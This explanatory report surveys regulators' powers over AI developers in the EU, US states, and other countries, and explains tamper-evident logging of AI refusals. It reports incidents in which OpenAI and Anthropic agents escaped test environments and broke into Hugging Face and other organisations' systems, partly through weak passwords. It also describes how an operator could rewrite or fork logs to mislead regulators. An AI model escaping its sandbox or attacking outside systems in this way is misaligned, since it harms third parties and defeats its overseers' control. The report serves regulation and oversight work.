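Article 92 provides for access through programming interfaces or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which spells out the details, goes further by letting the Commission ask for model weights, access to the infrastructure hosting the model, and the ability to inspect and change the system's state while using it. The Commission may also ask for every level of access that the provider's own employees have. The Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* dates the regulation's entry into force to 10 August 2026. A provider might argue in court that the Commission has exceeded what Article 92 allows, but the phrase "further appropriate technical means" is loose enough to make that difficult.

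The Commission may also require a provider to switch off any logging of the Commission's access, as far as necessary to protect the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation. A provider that could read the test questions might adjust its model or its answers to suit them. But if the provider and the Commission later dispute what a test showed, the provider will have no record of its own to compare with the Commission's.

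Outside experts may run the evaluation. In judging their independence, the Commission must consider shared ownership, staff or resources, earlier work for the Commission, and any contract with an AI provider over at least the previous 12 months. Such a contract does not automatically disqualify an expert. This is probably sensible, since a strict rule might exclude many people with relevant experience. Providers may object to an expert, and the Commission may dismiss one whose independence comes into serious doubt.

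If the findings are bad, Article 93 lets the Commission ask a provider to comply with its duties, to reduce a systemic risk about which an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The provider can offer commitments, which the Commission can make binding. In an urgent case, the Commission can keep a model off the market on a provisional finding before it opens formal proceedings. It can also reopen a closed case if it finds that it relied on incomplete or misleading information, which gives a company some reason not to conceal information even after a case has closed in its favour.

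Articles 91 to 93 do not let officials enter a provider's premises. The outside researchers who read transcripts of OpenAI's agents did so by agreement. The Commission could demand the same transcripts, but OpenAI would gather and send them.

### The inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic

The incident those researchers examined, in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, also became the first major test of the Commission's powers. Anthropic had a similar incident. KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* (2026) reports that a misconfiguration at Anthropic's testing partner, Irregular, gave its Claude model real internet access during cybersecurity tests. Claude got into the systems of three organisations, partly by exploiting weak passwords.

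Both companies told the Commission about these incidents before the public knew, officials said in Reuters' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (2026). The Commission's new powers began two days after the officials spoke. By 1 September, the Commission had asked more than 30 AI companies for information on safety, security and copyright, according to Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026).

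Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, described further requests in ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). The Commission had first asked how companies used outside experts to test their models and how they monitored models already on the market. On 6 November it asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents there had been, which had occurred in Europe, and which models had caused them.

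Virkkunen said that the companies had filed incident reports but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture. It had learned of some cases from the press, and the companies themselves sometimes did not know what their agents were doing. A fine for incomplete answers is of limited help in such cases because a company can't report an incident it hasn't noticed.

The companies replied on 24 November, according to KultureGeek. On 4 December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings that month, or possibly in January. A Commission spokesperson told Bloomberg that the Commission had so far only sent requests for information, although some outlets had announced an investigation in October. A breach could cost a company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

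The companies may have a defence, because the agents escaped during testing. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model, reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". Article 2 also excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports that some lawyers therefore think the Act doesn't apply to models still under test. A Commission official replied that the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but that they take effect once a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face.

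The official's reply is hard to reconcile with the Act's text. Under the Act, a company places a model on the market by supplying it for distribution or use in the course of business, and a company is not supplying an agent to anyone when the agent breaks into another company's servers. Article 2 keeps real-world testing within the Act's scope, but that term covers planned trials of a system for its intended purpose, not an accidental escape.

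The Commission has a better argument in Article 55, which requires providers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks that may stem from developing them, as well as selling them. Bloomberg's sources suggested such a case, in which the incidents would count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The companies could answer that Article 55 doesn't cover a model still in research, because the definition of a general-purpose model excludes it. That answer would fail for any model already on sale when the tests took place, so the Commission's question about which models were involved is important.

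## What may authorities demand in the United States and elsewhere?

US law gives officials far less access to AI models than EU law gives the European Commission. Three states require the largest AI developers to publish safety statements and report serious incidents, and Illinois will also require a yearly outside audit from 2028. Otherwise, officials in these states mostly see what companies write for them. Laws elsewhere vary widely in who may see what, when, and what a company risks by refusing.

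### Three state laws on frontier developers

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 share a core template, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Their main duties apply to "large frontier developers", companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
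|---|---|---|---|
| In force from | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 |
| The public sees | Safety framework; report on each new model | Safety framework; report on each new model | Safety framework; report on each new model |
| Officials receive incident reports | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours |
| Outside audit | None | None | Yearly from 2028 |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

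A safety framework is a company's account of how it assesses and limits catastrophic risks. The report on each new model is more specific. According to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, the Illinois report covers matters such as the model's languages, intended uses and restrictions, and large developers must add their risk assessment results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. A reader can therefore learn that outsiders tested the model, but not necessarily what they were allowed to see. SB 53 also lets a company redact trade secrets and security details if it keeps the unredacted version for five years. It forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk, though spotting one would take inside information.

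Incident reports go to officials and mostly aren't made public. The California Legislature's *SB 53* exempts them from the state's public records law, along with companies' assessments of the risks of using their own models internally. In Illinois, the emergency management agency and the Attorney General receive incident reports, and the deadline shortens to 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury, according to Illinois Senate Republicans' *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026).

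The laws cover only a narrow range of harm. California's definition of catastrophic risk starts at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single event, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. Grok's sexualised images would have fallen far below that threshold. It is unclear whether SB 53 required OpenAI to report its agents' break-in at Hugging Face, because most of the incidents the law lists involve death or injury. The governor later asked for a definition that would cover such cases, which suggests that the existing one doesn't reliably cover them.

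Illinois goes further by requiring audits. Each year, developers must hire an independent third party to check their compliance, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* by Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026). The law also sets rules for the auditor's access and for keeping and publishing the results, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). But the audit checks compliance, and each developer writes much of its own safety framework, so an auditor could truthfully report that a company had followed a poor plan.

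The fines under the Illinois law may be too small to deter companies. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) reports that only the state's Attorney General can enforce the law, with a maximum fine of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For a company just above the revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2% of a year's revenue. The EU's maximum fine for providers of general-purpose models is at least 3% of a year's revenue.

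New York has opened registration for the developers its law covers, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). Registration helps officials identify whom to question, but it doesn't give them anything to compare with the answers.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a guide to putting SB 53 into practice, describes the law as trusting companies to manage risks and disclose their evidence while government bodies verify their claims. So far the law provides much less for verification than for trust, since it sets up reporting channels and penalties for violations but no routine inspection. The guide calls for California to strengthen outside assessment and ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

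California's Attorney General can also subpoena documents under investigative powers that predate SB 53. In November 2026 the Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over cyberattacks by its agents, CalMatters reported. Parties to a lawsuit can normally demand documents and question witnesses under oath, so the state might learn more about those agents from this case than from any SB 53 filing. But a lawsuit comes after the harm, and the company can fight each demand in court.

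### California's rules for auditors

In September 2026 California passed two laws that regulate AI auditors without requiring any company to hire one. Under AB 1405, auditors must register with the state's Government Operations Agency. Under SB 813, they can also apply to that agency for a credential as an "independent verification organisation", or IVO.

From 1 January 2029, nobody may sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" in California without registering, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). Such an audit examines the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. On a plain reading, that includes checking whether a company has an incident-reporting process, but not testing whether its model can help design a weapon, unless state law requires such a test. New York City's older law on audits of hiring tools is also narrow, but it requires the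 employers it covers to have their tools audited.

The independence rules bar an auditor from having a financial, business or other interest that would reasonably be expected to impair its objectivity, and from evaluating its own earlier work. According to Mondaq, an auditor also may not assign anyone who, within the previous 12 months, held material responsibility at the audited company for the matter under audit. An earlier draft would also have barred auditors from taking a job with the company for a year after the audit. The final law only bars them from seeking or accepting one during the audit, so an auditor who hopes to be hired afterwards still has a reason to be lenient.

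Under the statute reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), an IVO may also accept payment at reasonable market rates from the company it assesses, but the payment may not depend on the result. This removes the most direct financial pressure on the IVO, though the company can still hire a different one the next year.

Each audit report must state the audit's scope and limitations, so a reader could at least tell what the auditor had not examined. It must also cover the results, the supporting documentation, how to fix any deficiencies, and whether the company followed its own safety standards. The auditor signs and dates a statement that the audit complied with the law, and keeps the report and supporting documents for at least ten years.

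AB 1405 requires the auditor to give the report to the audited company, not to the state. IVOs must report annually to the agency and the legislature, but only on their own methods, governance, funding and application details. The state may therefore learn very little about what IVOs find. It could probably see more if it investigated an auditor for misconduct.

SB 813 gives companies one reason to volunteer for an audit. If somebody sues a company over harm from its AI system, an audit that followed a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of," the case. Mondaq suggests that courts may treat an audit as a mitigating factor. An audit could also help the person suing if the auditor reported a flaw that the company then ignored.

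California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 18 September, brought the agency's deadlines forward. The agency must publish the criteria for IVOs by 1 May 2027 and set up the auditor registry by 1 December 2027. The ban on unregistered audits still starts in 2029, because the statute sets that date.

Virginia's legislature has told a state commission to study the licensing of AI auditors, and a bill could follow in early 2027, according to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*.

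### What California may do next

The order also required the agency to consult national experts and recommend changes to the law. The agency has now done so in a report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, with advice from four experts. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* dates the report to 16 November, the deadline in the order. Newsom released it two days later.

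The recommendations would fill several of the gaps in the present laws. The state would set baseline standards and require independent testing throughout a model's training, development and use, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Licensed IVOs would have sufficient access to the models and would give state regulators their unredacted findings, so regulators would no longer have to rely on the version a company was willing to publish.

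The report also suggests that state officials could assign evaluations to auditors instead of letting companies choose their auditors. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships with the [AI] labs", CalMatters reported. State assignment would reduce that pressure more directly than a conflict-of-interest rule, because an auditor that annoyed a company would not lose the next contract. But it would require officials who know enough about AI to match auditors to the work.

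Companies would have 48 hours instead of 15 days to report a critical safety incident, and would have to disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development. Whistleblower protections would extend to contractors and former employees. In an emergency, the state could order a company to shut down a model immediately. The company could challenge the order in court but would have to comply in the meantime unless a judge suspended it.

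None of the report's proposals are binding yet. Legislators can introduce bills from 7 December, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on incident reporting and shutdown powers. The report covers only catastrophic risk, so even if all its proposals became law, they would do little to help a regulator investigate something like the Grok images.

### Federal powers and proposals

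The closest thing to a general federal power to demand information is an old provision, Section 6(b) of the Federal Trade Commission Act. It lets the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a consumer protection agency, order companies to answer questions in writing, under oath if it wishes, even when it suspects no offence. In September 2025 the FTC sent such orders to seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and xAI, about chatbots that act as companions to children. Companies that ignore an order can face daily penalties. But the agency receives answers and documents that the companies themselves prepare.

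Members of Congress have put forward three larger proposals. As of 4 December 2026, none was law, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). Each would create a regulator within the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

Representative Lori Trahan's proposed FRONTIER Act would require the largest AI companies to submit their models to independent audits, as CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reported in September. OpenAI supported parts of it, the first time the company had backed a federal requirement for outside assessment. Trahan has since revised the bill. The new version sets no binding federal safety standards, so it is unclear what an assessor would measure a model against.

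Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require government approval before a company releases an advanced model. A company that failed to satisfy the regulator, for instance by withholding evidence, couldn't release its model. Under a law that relies on fines, officials must notice the refusal, prove it and collect the money. Approval would be less useful against dangers that arise before release, as the Hugging Face break-in did.

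The SAFE AI Act is still a discussion draft, with one Republican backer. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models harm third parties in unintended ways. It would also allow the government to require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would start only after 18 months.

### Brokers' records as a precedent

US brokers are already subject to a much stricter record-keeping rule than any in these AI laws. Rule 17a-4 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, sets how long brokers must keep records, in what form, and how they must hand them over. Brokers must keep order records and business messages for at least three years and ledgers for at least six.

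For electronic records, a broker can choose between two methods:

1. It can use storage that nobody can overwrite or erase.
2. It can keep an audit trail of every change and deletion, with the time and the person responsible, from which an examiner can recreate the original record.

The storage system must also check automatically that it is saving records completely and accurately. When SEC staff ask for records, the broker must promptly provide true, complete and current copies. The broker must name an executive or outside party who has access to the electronic records and agrees to supply them if the broker fails to. An AI law could borrow nearly all of this. Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires logs but does not require protecting them against rewriting.

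The rule works less well for records that never enter the system. In December 2021 JPMorgan's brokerage arm agreed to pay the SEC $125 million after admitting that employees had for years discussed business over WhatsApp, text messages and personal email. The firm had not kept those messages. An examiner who tested only the official archive could have found every stored message intact without learning that the others existed.

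Rule 17a-4 also does not require a broker to show which version of its trading software produced an order, or that the software works. In August 2012 the broker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. According to the SEC's 2013 order, a technician had failed to copy new code to one of eight servers, and old code on that server sent many unintended orders. Perfect records of those orders would have shown what Knight bought and sold, but not why the software sent them. The SEC fined Knight $12 million under a different rule, which requires brokers to have controls that stop erroneous orders before they reach the market.

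An AI regulator would likewise need separate powers over records and systems. A rule like SEC Rule 17a-4 could require a company to preserve every logged refusal by a chatbot, but those records might not show which model or filter produced each refusal.

### Twenty jurisdictions without a frontier developer

Most governments have to regulate models that companies build elsewhere. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) examines the rules of 19 countries and the EU. The countries include the UK, Japan, South Korea, Kenya, Nigeria and Peru. None has a developer that has trained a model above California's threshold of 10²⁶ operations.

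Five researchers searched laws, guidance and national strategies for provisions on assessing large-scale risks, evaluating models or verifying claims about them, prohibiting dangerous uses or capabilities, and reporting serious incidents. They accepted only primary texts published by 30 July 2026, and recorded a provision as absent only after completing a predefined search.

Sixteen of the 20 jurisdictions have provisions in at least three of the four areas, and 11 have provisions in all four. But only five have more than one provision in every area, and only 22% of all the provisions are in binding law. Three-quarters of the binding instruments don't define general-purpose AI.

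Outside the EU, none of these jurisdictions legally requires developers to have their models evaluated. Several governments have set up bodies that can evaluate models, but almost none has the power to act on its findings. Prohibitions target what people do with a system nearly four times as often as what the system can do, so an authority usually has to wait until somebody has misused a system before it can act.

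These counts probably understate what some authorities can demand. The survey leaves out national security rules, most general laws that don't single out general-purpose AI, and any audit duty that doesn't specify what the auditor must examine. A data protection authority's general power to search a company's offices might therefore not appear in the figures, although it could be the country's most useful power.

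### South Korea, the United Kingdom and China

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, requires developers of the largest models to assess and reduce risks throughout a model's life and to report the results to the science ministry. If the ministry suspects a breach, Article 40 lets it demand material and send officials into company offices to inspect books and documents. It can then order the company to stop or correct the breach.

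Ignoring such an order can bring a fine of up to 30 million won, roughly $20,000, though the ministry announced a grace period of at least a year for fines. The Act doesn't list refusing the inspection itself as a finable offence. For a large developer, the main harm from defying the ministry would be to its reputation.

The United Kingdom has no comparable AI statute. Its AI Security Institute tests leading models only if their developers agree. However, British regulators have strong powers where another law applies. Under section 100 of the Online Safety Act, Ofcom can require an online service to let it watch remotely as the service's algorithms operate or as the company runs a test that Ofcom has specified. This gives Ofcom evidence of how the system behaves that it could not get from records alone. Failing to comply with an information notice is a crime, and fines for breaching the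 Act can reach £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

The UK's data protection regulator can likewise order a compulsory audit, enter premises and observe how a company processes personal data. Section 148 of the Data Protection Act makes it a crime to destroy or falsify information that the regulator has demanded, if the aim is to keep it from the regulator. These powers can give regulators extensive access to an AI company, but only for matters that those laws cover, which is why Ofcom could not use its powers over the standalone Grok service.

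China demands more before a service opens. Under its 2023 Interim Measures for generative AI services, a provider must undergo a security assessment and file details of its algorithms with the authorities if it offers the public a service that could influence opinion. A 2024 technical document for these assessments, TC260-003, sets numerical targets. In one test, the assessor samples at least 300 questions that the model should refuse, and the model must refuse at least 95% of them. The provider may conduct the assessment itself or hire someone else to do it. Either way, the result describes how the tested version handled the sampled questions, and is weak evidence of how the model will handle the public's questions six months later.

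Chinese officials can also inspect a service after it opens. Article 19 requires the provider to explain the source, size and type of its training data, its labelling rules and how its algorithms work, and to give technical help. A provider that breaks the rules and refuses to correct the problem can lose the right to offer the service, a far more serious penalty than South Korea's fine. The Measures exempt companies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the Chinese public, so they would not cover a model in internal testing.

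### Records, models and staff abroad

All these powers are weaker when a company's staff or records are abroad. A company may have customers in one country, engineers in another and logs on a cloud provider's servers in a third. A regulator can order the company to produce those logs, but its officials generally can't enter a foreign data centre without the host government's consent.

One remedy is to require a local contact. South Korea's Act applies to conduct abroad that affects the Korean market or users in Korea, and it requires large foreign AI companies without a Korean address to appoint a domestic representative, to whom the ministry can send demands. But the representative may have neither the model nor the records. Similarly, X's Brazilian subsidiary argued that it was legally separate from xAI.

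A company with no presence in a regulator's country may simply refuse its demands. In October 2025 Ofcom fined 4chan, an American message board, £20,000 for failing to answer a request for information. 4chan's lawyers had already said it would not pay any fine, and the site had sued Ofcom in a US court. Ofcom can ask British courts to make other businesses cut off payments or access to a site. China's Interim Measures are more direct and let the authorities have a foreign service blocked. Blocking protects local users from the service but doesn't give the regulator the records.

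Sometimes one government forbids a company to comply with another's demand for records. Article 36 of China's Data Security Law bars organisations in China from giving data stored there to foreign judicial or law enforcement bodies without official approval. An AI company with records in Shanghai could therefore break Chinese law by answering an American subpoena without that approval.

In financial auditing, a regulator has overcome this kind of obstacle. For more than a decade, Chinese authorities prevented the PCAOB from fully inspecting firms in mainland China and Hong Kong that audited companies listed in the United States. In 2020 Congress threatened to ban trading in those companies' shares if the inspections remained impossible. The two sides reached an agreement in 2022, and PCAOB inspectors reviewed audit files and questioned staff in Hong Kong. They found serious deficiencies in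 seven of the first eight audits they examined.

The threat worked because Chinese companies valued access to American investors. Few of the countries in the survey by Schwab and colleagues could put similar pressure on an AI company, and they may not be able to rely on the EU to do it for them. The survey describes an argument that companies can sell the same model everywhere but give full safety documents only to European customers, because documents are much cheaper to vary than models. It also cites the opposing view that the safety measures in the EU's code of practice apply to the model itself, and that making a different model for each market would cost too much. If that is right, other countries might get the safer model without the documents that show how it became safer. Their regulators could still test it from their own offices as ordinary users, as Brazil's authorities did with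 Grok.

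## What does a tamper-evident export prove?

A regulator that can demand a company's logs still has to find out whether the company edited them before handing them over. A well-made cryptographic export helps by letting an outsider confirm, without contacting the company, whose key signed the records and that they haven't changed since a particular moment. It can't establish that the records were true at that moment.

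Most of the mechanisms in a tamper-evident export serve to establish that moment and make it as early as possible. They are standard, and designers of AI record formats combine them in similar ways.

### Hashes, chains and signatures

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length. SHA-256, the usual choice, produces 32 bytes. The same file always gives the same hash, changing one character gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same hash. A regulator that holds the hash of a log can therefore hash the log again a year later and compare the two. If they match, the log has not changed since the first hash was computed.

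Logs grow all the time, so operators often use a hash chain, in which each entry contains the hash of the entry before it:

`entry(i) contains H(entry(i−1))`

Suppose each entry in a log of 2,000 entries stores the hash of the entry before it. If somebody changes entry 700, its hash no longer matches the one stored in entry 701. Correcting the stored hash changes entry 701's own hash, which then no longer matches the one stored in entry 702, and so on to the end of the log.

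Anyone who controls the whole log can change an entry and then correct every later one to match. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) describes a recorder for the actions of AI agents that typically took about 48 millionths of a second to add an entry to the chain. At that speed, an operator could rebuild a chain of 2,000 entries in about a tenth of a second, and the new chain would be as consistent as the old one.

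The operator can digitally sign the latest hash in the chain with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. Because the latest hash depends on every earlier entry, one signature covers the whole log. An intruder who alters the log without stealing the key can't produce a valid signature for the altered version, but the operator can rebuild the chain and sign it with the same key. The signature does make the log hard to disown, because the operator can't easily blame somebody else for writing an entry that turns out to be false.

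### Merkle trees

Chains are awkward for checking a single record. To connect entry 700 to the signed hash at the end, an auditor has to work through every entry in between, many of which may concern other people. A Merkle tree avoids this. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, by Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, defines a form of Merkle tree that later standards have reused. It was designed for public logs of the certificates that websites use to prove their identity to browsers, but it works for any kind of data.

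The log's operator hashes each record, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats this until only one hash, the root, is left:

`leaf = H(0x00 ‖ record)`

`node = H(0x01 ‖ left ‖ right)`

The sign ‖ joins two strings end to end. The prefixes 0x00 and 0x01 distinguish the two kinds of hash, so that nobody can pass off a pair of hashes as a record. If the number of records, n, is not a power of two, the left branch takes the first k records, where k is the largest power of two below n, and the right branch takes the rest. A change to any record changes the root.

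The specification includes an example with seven records, d0 to d6. To prove that d3 is in the tree, the log's operator supplies three hashes: one for d2, one covering d0 and d1, and one covering d4 to d6. The auditor then takes four steps:

1. Hash d3.
2. Combine the result with the hash for d2, which gives the hash covering d2 and d3.
3. Combine that with the hash covering d0 and d1, which gives the hash covering d0 to d3.
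4. Combine that with the hash covering d4 to d6, which gives the root.

If the answer equals the signed root, d3 is in the tree. This is an inclusion proof, and the auditor never sees the other six records.

Each combining step can double the number of records covered, so a proof for a log of n records needs at most log₂ n hashes, rounded up. That is 10 hashes for 1,000 records, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024, and 20 for a million. Making the log a thousand times larger therefore adds ten hashes, or 320 bytes.

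A consistency proof shows that a log has only been added to since an earlier date. Suppose an auditor saved the root when the log had four records, and it now has seven. The saved root covers d0 to d3. The operator supplies one hash covering d4 to d6, and the auditor combines the two. If the result matches the current root, the first four records are unchanged and in the same order. Other sizes can need more hashes, but Laurie and colleagues put the limit at 21 for a log of a million records.

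Neither kind of proof can detect an event that nobody recorded.

### Receipts and outside timestamps

These proofs are only as reliable as the root the auditor checks them against. An operator that can secretly replace the root can still rewrite the log, so someone outside the company needs to hold a copy of the root.

One solution is for an outside service to run the log. In June 2026 the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an internet standards body, published a general design for this as RFC 9943, *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains*, by Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues. It describes a transparency service that keeps a transparency log for other organisations. A company submits a signed statement. The service checks the signature and applies its admission rules, which it must make available to everyone who relies on the log. It then adds the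 statement to the log and returns a receipt, which the company can pass on to anyone.

Birkholz and colleagues compare registering a statement to having a document notarised. A notary who witnesses a signature doesn't vouch for what the document says, and registration likewise proves only that the company produced the statement. The company can also choose which statements to register.

*CBOR Object Signing and Encryption (COSE) Receipts* (Steele, Birkholz and colleagues, 2026) defines a receipt as containing the size of the tree, the record's position in it, the hashes for the inclusion proof, and the service's signature on the root. A receipt normally leaves out the root, so the auditor has to compute it from the record and the proof, then check the signature against it. If anyone has changed the record, the computed root will be wrong and the signature won't match. Leaving out the root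 also guards against software that accepts a genuine signature without checking that it belongs to this record. The auditor can do all of this offline with the service's public key.

A company can also keep its own log and periodically send only the root to a time-stamp authority, which signs the root and the time without seeing the records. Even a transparency service may need this kind of check, because its operator could rebuild the entire log with altered content. Kamimura (2026), in *Verifiable AI Provenance Framework (VAP)*, therefore suggests regularly publishing roots in places that the log's operator doesn't control.

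Suppose the image service has its root stamped at midnight on Monday, and on Thursday somebody changes one of Monday's records and rebuilds the log. The rebuilt root for Monday no longer matches the stamped one, and nobody can produce a valid consistency proof between the stamped log and the new one. Inventing a record on Thursday and dating it Monday also fails, because the record isn't in Monday's tree.

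Until midnight on Monday, however, the operator could still change anything it had recorded that day. More frequent stamping shortens this window. For an agent that produces one record a second, Bindschaedler and colleagues calculate a window of about 17 minutes if the operator publishes a root after every 1,000 records, and ten seconds if it publishes after every 10. On a cheap blockchain network, this change raises the projected cost per 100,000 records from about $0.23 to $22.95. Cost is therefore hardly an obstacle, but an operator may still delay publication on purpose, and someone outside has to be watching to notice the delay.

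The same researchers tested which layer catches which kind of tampering, by altering a log of 10,000 made-up events at ten different positions.

| Tampering | Caught by chain alone | With Merkle tree added | With outside publication added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editing an entry | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Deleting an entry | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Swapping entries | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Writing a second version of the log | 0% | 0% | 100% |

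The chain missed changes to the final entry because no later entry contained its hash, while the Merkle tree caught them because it already included the entry's original hash. The simulated attacker can't have recomputed the later hashes, or the chain would have caught no edits at all. The figures in the first two columns therefore apply only to an intruder who leaves those hashes unchanged. An operator with full control of the log could recompute them, and only the copy held outside would help detect the edits.

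### Two versions of the same log

The last row of the table concerns an operator that keeps two logs, identical up to some point and different afterwards. The operator could show one to the regulator and the other to a customer. Both would be internally consistent and have valid signatures, so neither reader could detect the fraud alone. Laurie and colleagues warn that a dishonest log operator could do this, and conclude that the log's users have to treat it as a trusted third party.

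Readers can catch an operator that shows them different versions of a log by comparing the signed roots they received. If two roots for the same log at the same size differ, the operator's signatures on them are evidence that it presented conflicting versions. Companies can also register their records with several services. IETF's *Merkle Tree Certificates* (2026) provides for "cosigners", outside services that sign views of a log to assert that it is operating correctly.

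A timestamp alone doesn't solve this problem. A timestamp authority signs whatever hash it receives, so a dishonest operator could have the roots of both versions stamped. The flight recorder instead numbers each batch of records and publishes its root on a public blockchain. The first root published for a batch counts, and a second one is evidence of misconduct. This works only if readers know in advance which blockchain account belongs to the operator. Otherwise, the company could later disown that account and present a different one.

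### An export from the image service

Kamimura's draft on refusal events, whose fourth revision appeared in October 2026, applies these tools to services like the hypothetical image generator. It defines four types of record. Every record has an identifier, a time and the name of the system that issued it, plus the following:

| Record | Meaning | Must also include | May also include |
|---|---|---|---|
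| ATTEMPT | A request arrived | Hash of the prompt; type of input | Model; content policy; disguised user identifier |
| DENY | The system refused | Identifier of the attempt | Type of harm; confidence score; reason; whether a person was involved |
| GENERATE | The system produced content | Identifier of the attempt | Hash of the content |
| ERROR | The system failed | Identifier of the attempt | Error code; description |

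The provider signs each record and should register it with a transparency service. A day with 1,000 requests produces 2,000 records, one for each request and one for each outcome. If the log held only these records, an inclusion proof would need up to 11 hashes.

The provider then gives the regulator an evidence pack, which typically contains the records, their receipts, the public keys for checking signatures, a list of contents with checksums, and the results of the provider's own completeness checks. The regulator should get the transparency service's key from the service itself, because a dishonest provider could forge both the records and the receipts and enclose keys that match the forgeries. The regulator should also repeat the provider's checks instead of relying on the enclosed results.

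For each refusal, the regulator confirms four things:

1. The receipts for the ATTEMPT and the DENY are both valid.
2. The provider's signatures on both records are valid.
3. The DENY refers to the identifier of that ATTEMPT.
4. The DENY is not dated earlier than the ATTEMPT.

It then applies the draft's counting rule to the whole file: 1,000 attempts = 930 generations + 60 refusals + 10 errors.

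The regulator has to match every outcome to its attempt as well as check the totals, because the totals would still balance if one attempt had two outcomes and another had none. An attempt without an outcome may be a request that was still in progress when the day ended, or the provider may have failed to log the outcome. An outcome without an attempt suggests a fabricated record or a logging failure. The transparency service will not find these problems, because the draft leaves the matching to auditors. Matching can't reveal that somebody removed a request together with its outcome, which the next section covers.

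Suppose the service produced one of the 40 harmful pictures at 2 p.m., and at 8 p.m. the provider changes the GENERATE record to a DENY. If the provider registered the original within seconds, the change is detectable because the altered record has a different hash and doesn't match the old receipt. The provider could register a DENY as an additional record, but then the attempt would have two recorded outcomes.

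If the provider registers its records once a day, at midnight, it can make the change before then without leaving a trace. The export will contain 929 generations, 61 refusals and 10 errors, which still add up to 1,000, and every signature and receipt will be valid. The export would look the same if a software fault had written DENY in the first place. The draft allows daily registration for voluntary use. It suggests registering within minutes where the law requires records, and within seconds for the highest assurance.

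Some of the draft's rules are hard to check from the export. No standard field records when the safety check began, so the regulator can't tell whether the system created the ATTEMPT before then, as the draft requires. The model and policy names are optional, and when present, they are only text that the provider's software wrote. Signed reports from hardware, which a later section covers, are one attempt at stronger evidence of what was running.

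If the records include the optional hash of each picture, a regulator that finds a harmful picture online could hash the file and look for the matching GENERATE record. A match would prove that the provider had logged the picture as its own. However, resizing or recompressing the picture changes its hash, and social networks often do both.

### Revealing part of a record

The refusal format hashes prompts for privacy, which protects long, unusual prompts better than short, predictable ones. Somebody with a list of likely prompts can hash each one and look for matches. Kamimura acknowledges this risk and recommends restricting access to the records, limiting how fast people can search them, and deleting them after a time. The first two measures don't help once somebody has a copy of the whole file.

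The usual defence is to add a salt, a random string that the operator keeps secret. Reilly (2026), in *Verifiable AI Governance and Data Privacy Records*, uses salts in a proposed format for registers of the AI systems an organisation runs. The operator hides each field of a record behind a commitment:

`c = H(n ‖ 0x00 ‖ s ‖ 0x00 ‖ v)`

Here n is the name of the field, v is its value, and s is a new salt of at least 128 bits. The register contains c but not s or v. Without the salt, testing even one guess at the value would require trying about 2¹²⁸ salts, which is not feasible. The operator can't later claim a different value either, because it would need to find another salt and value that give the same c.

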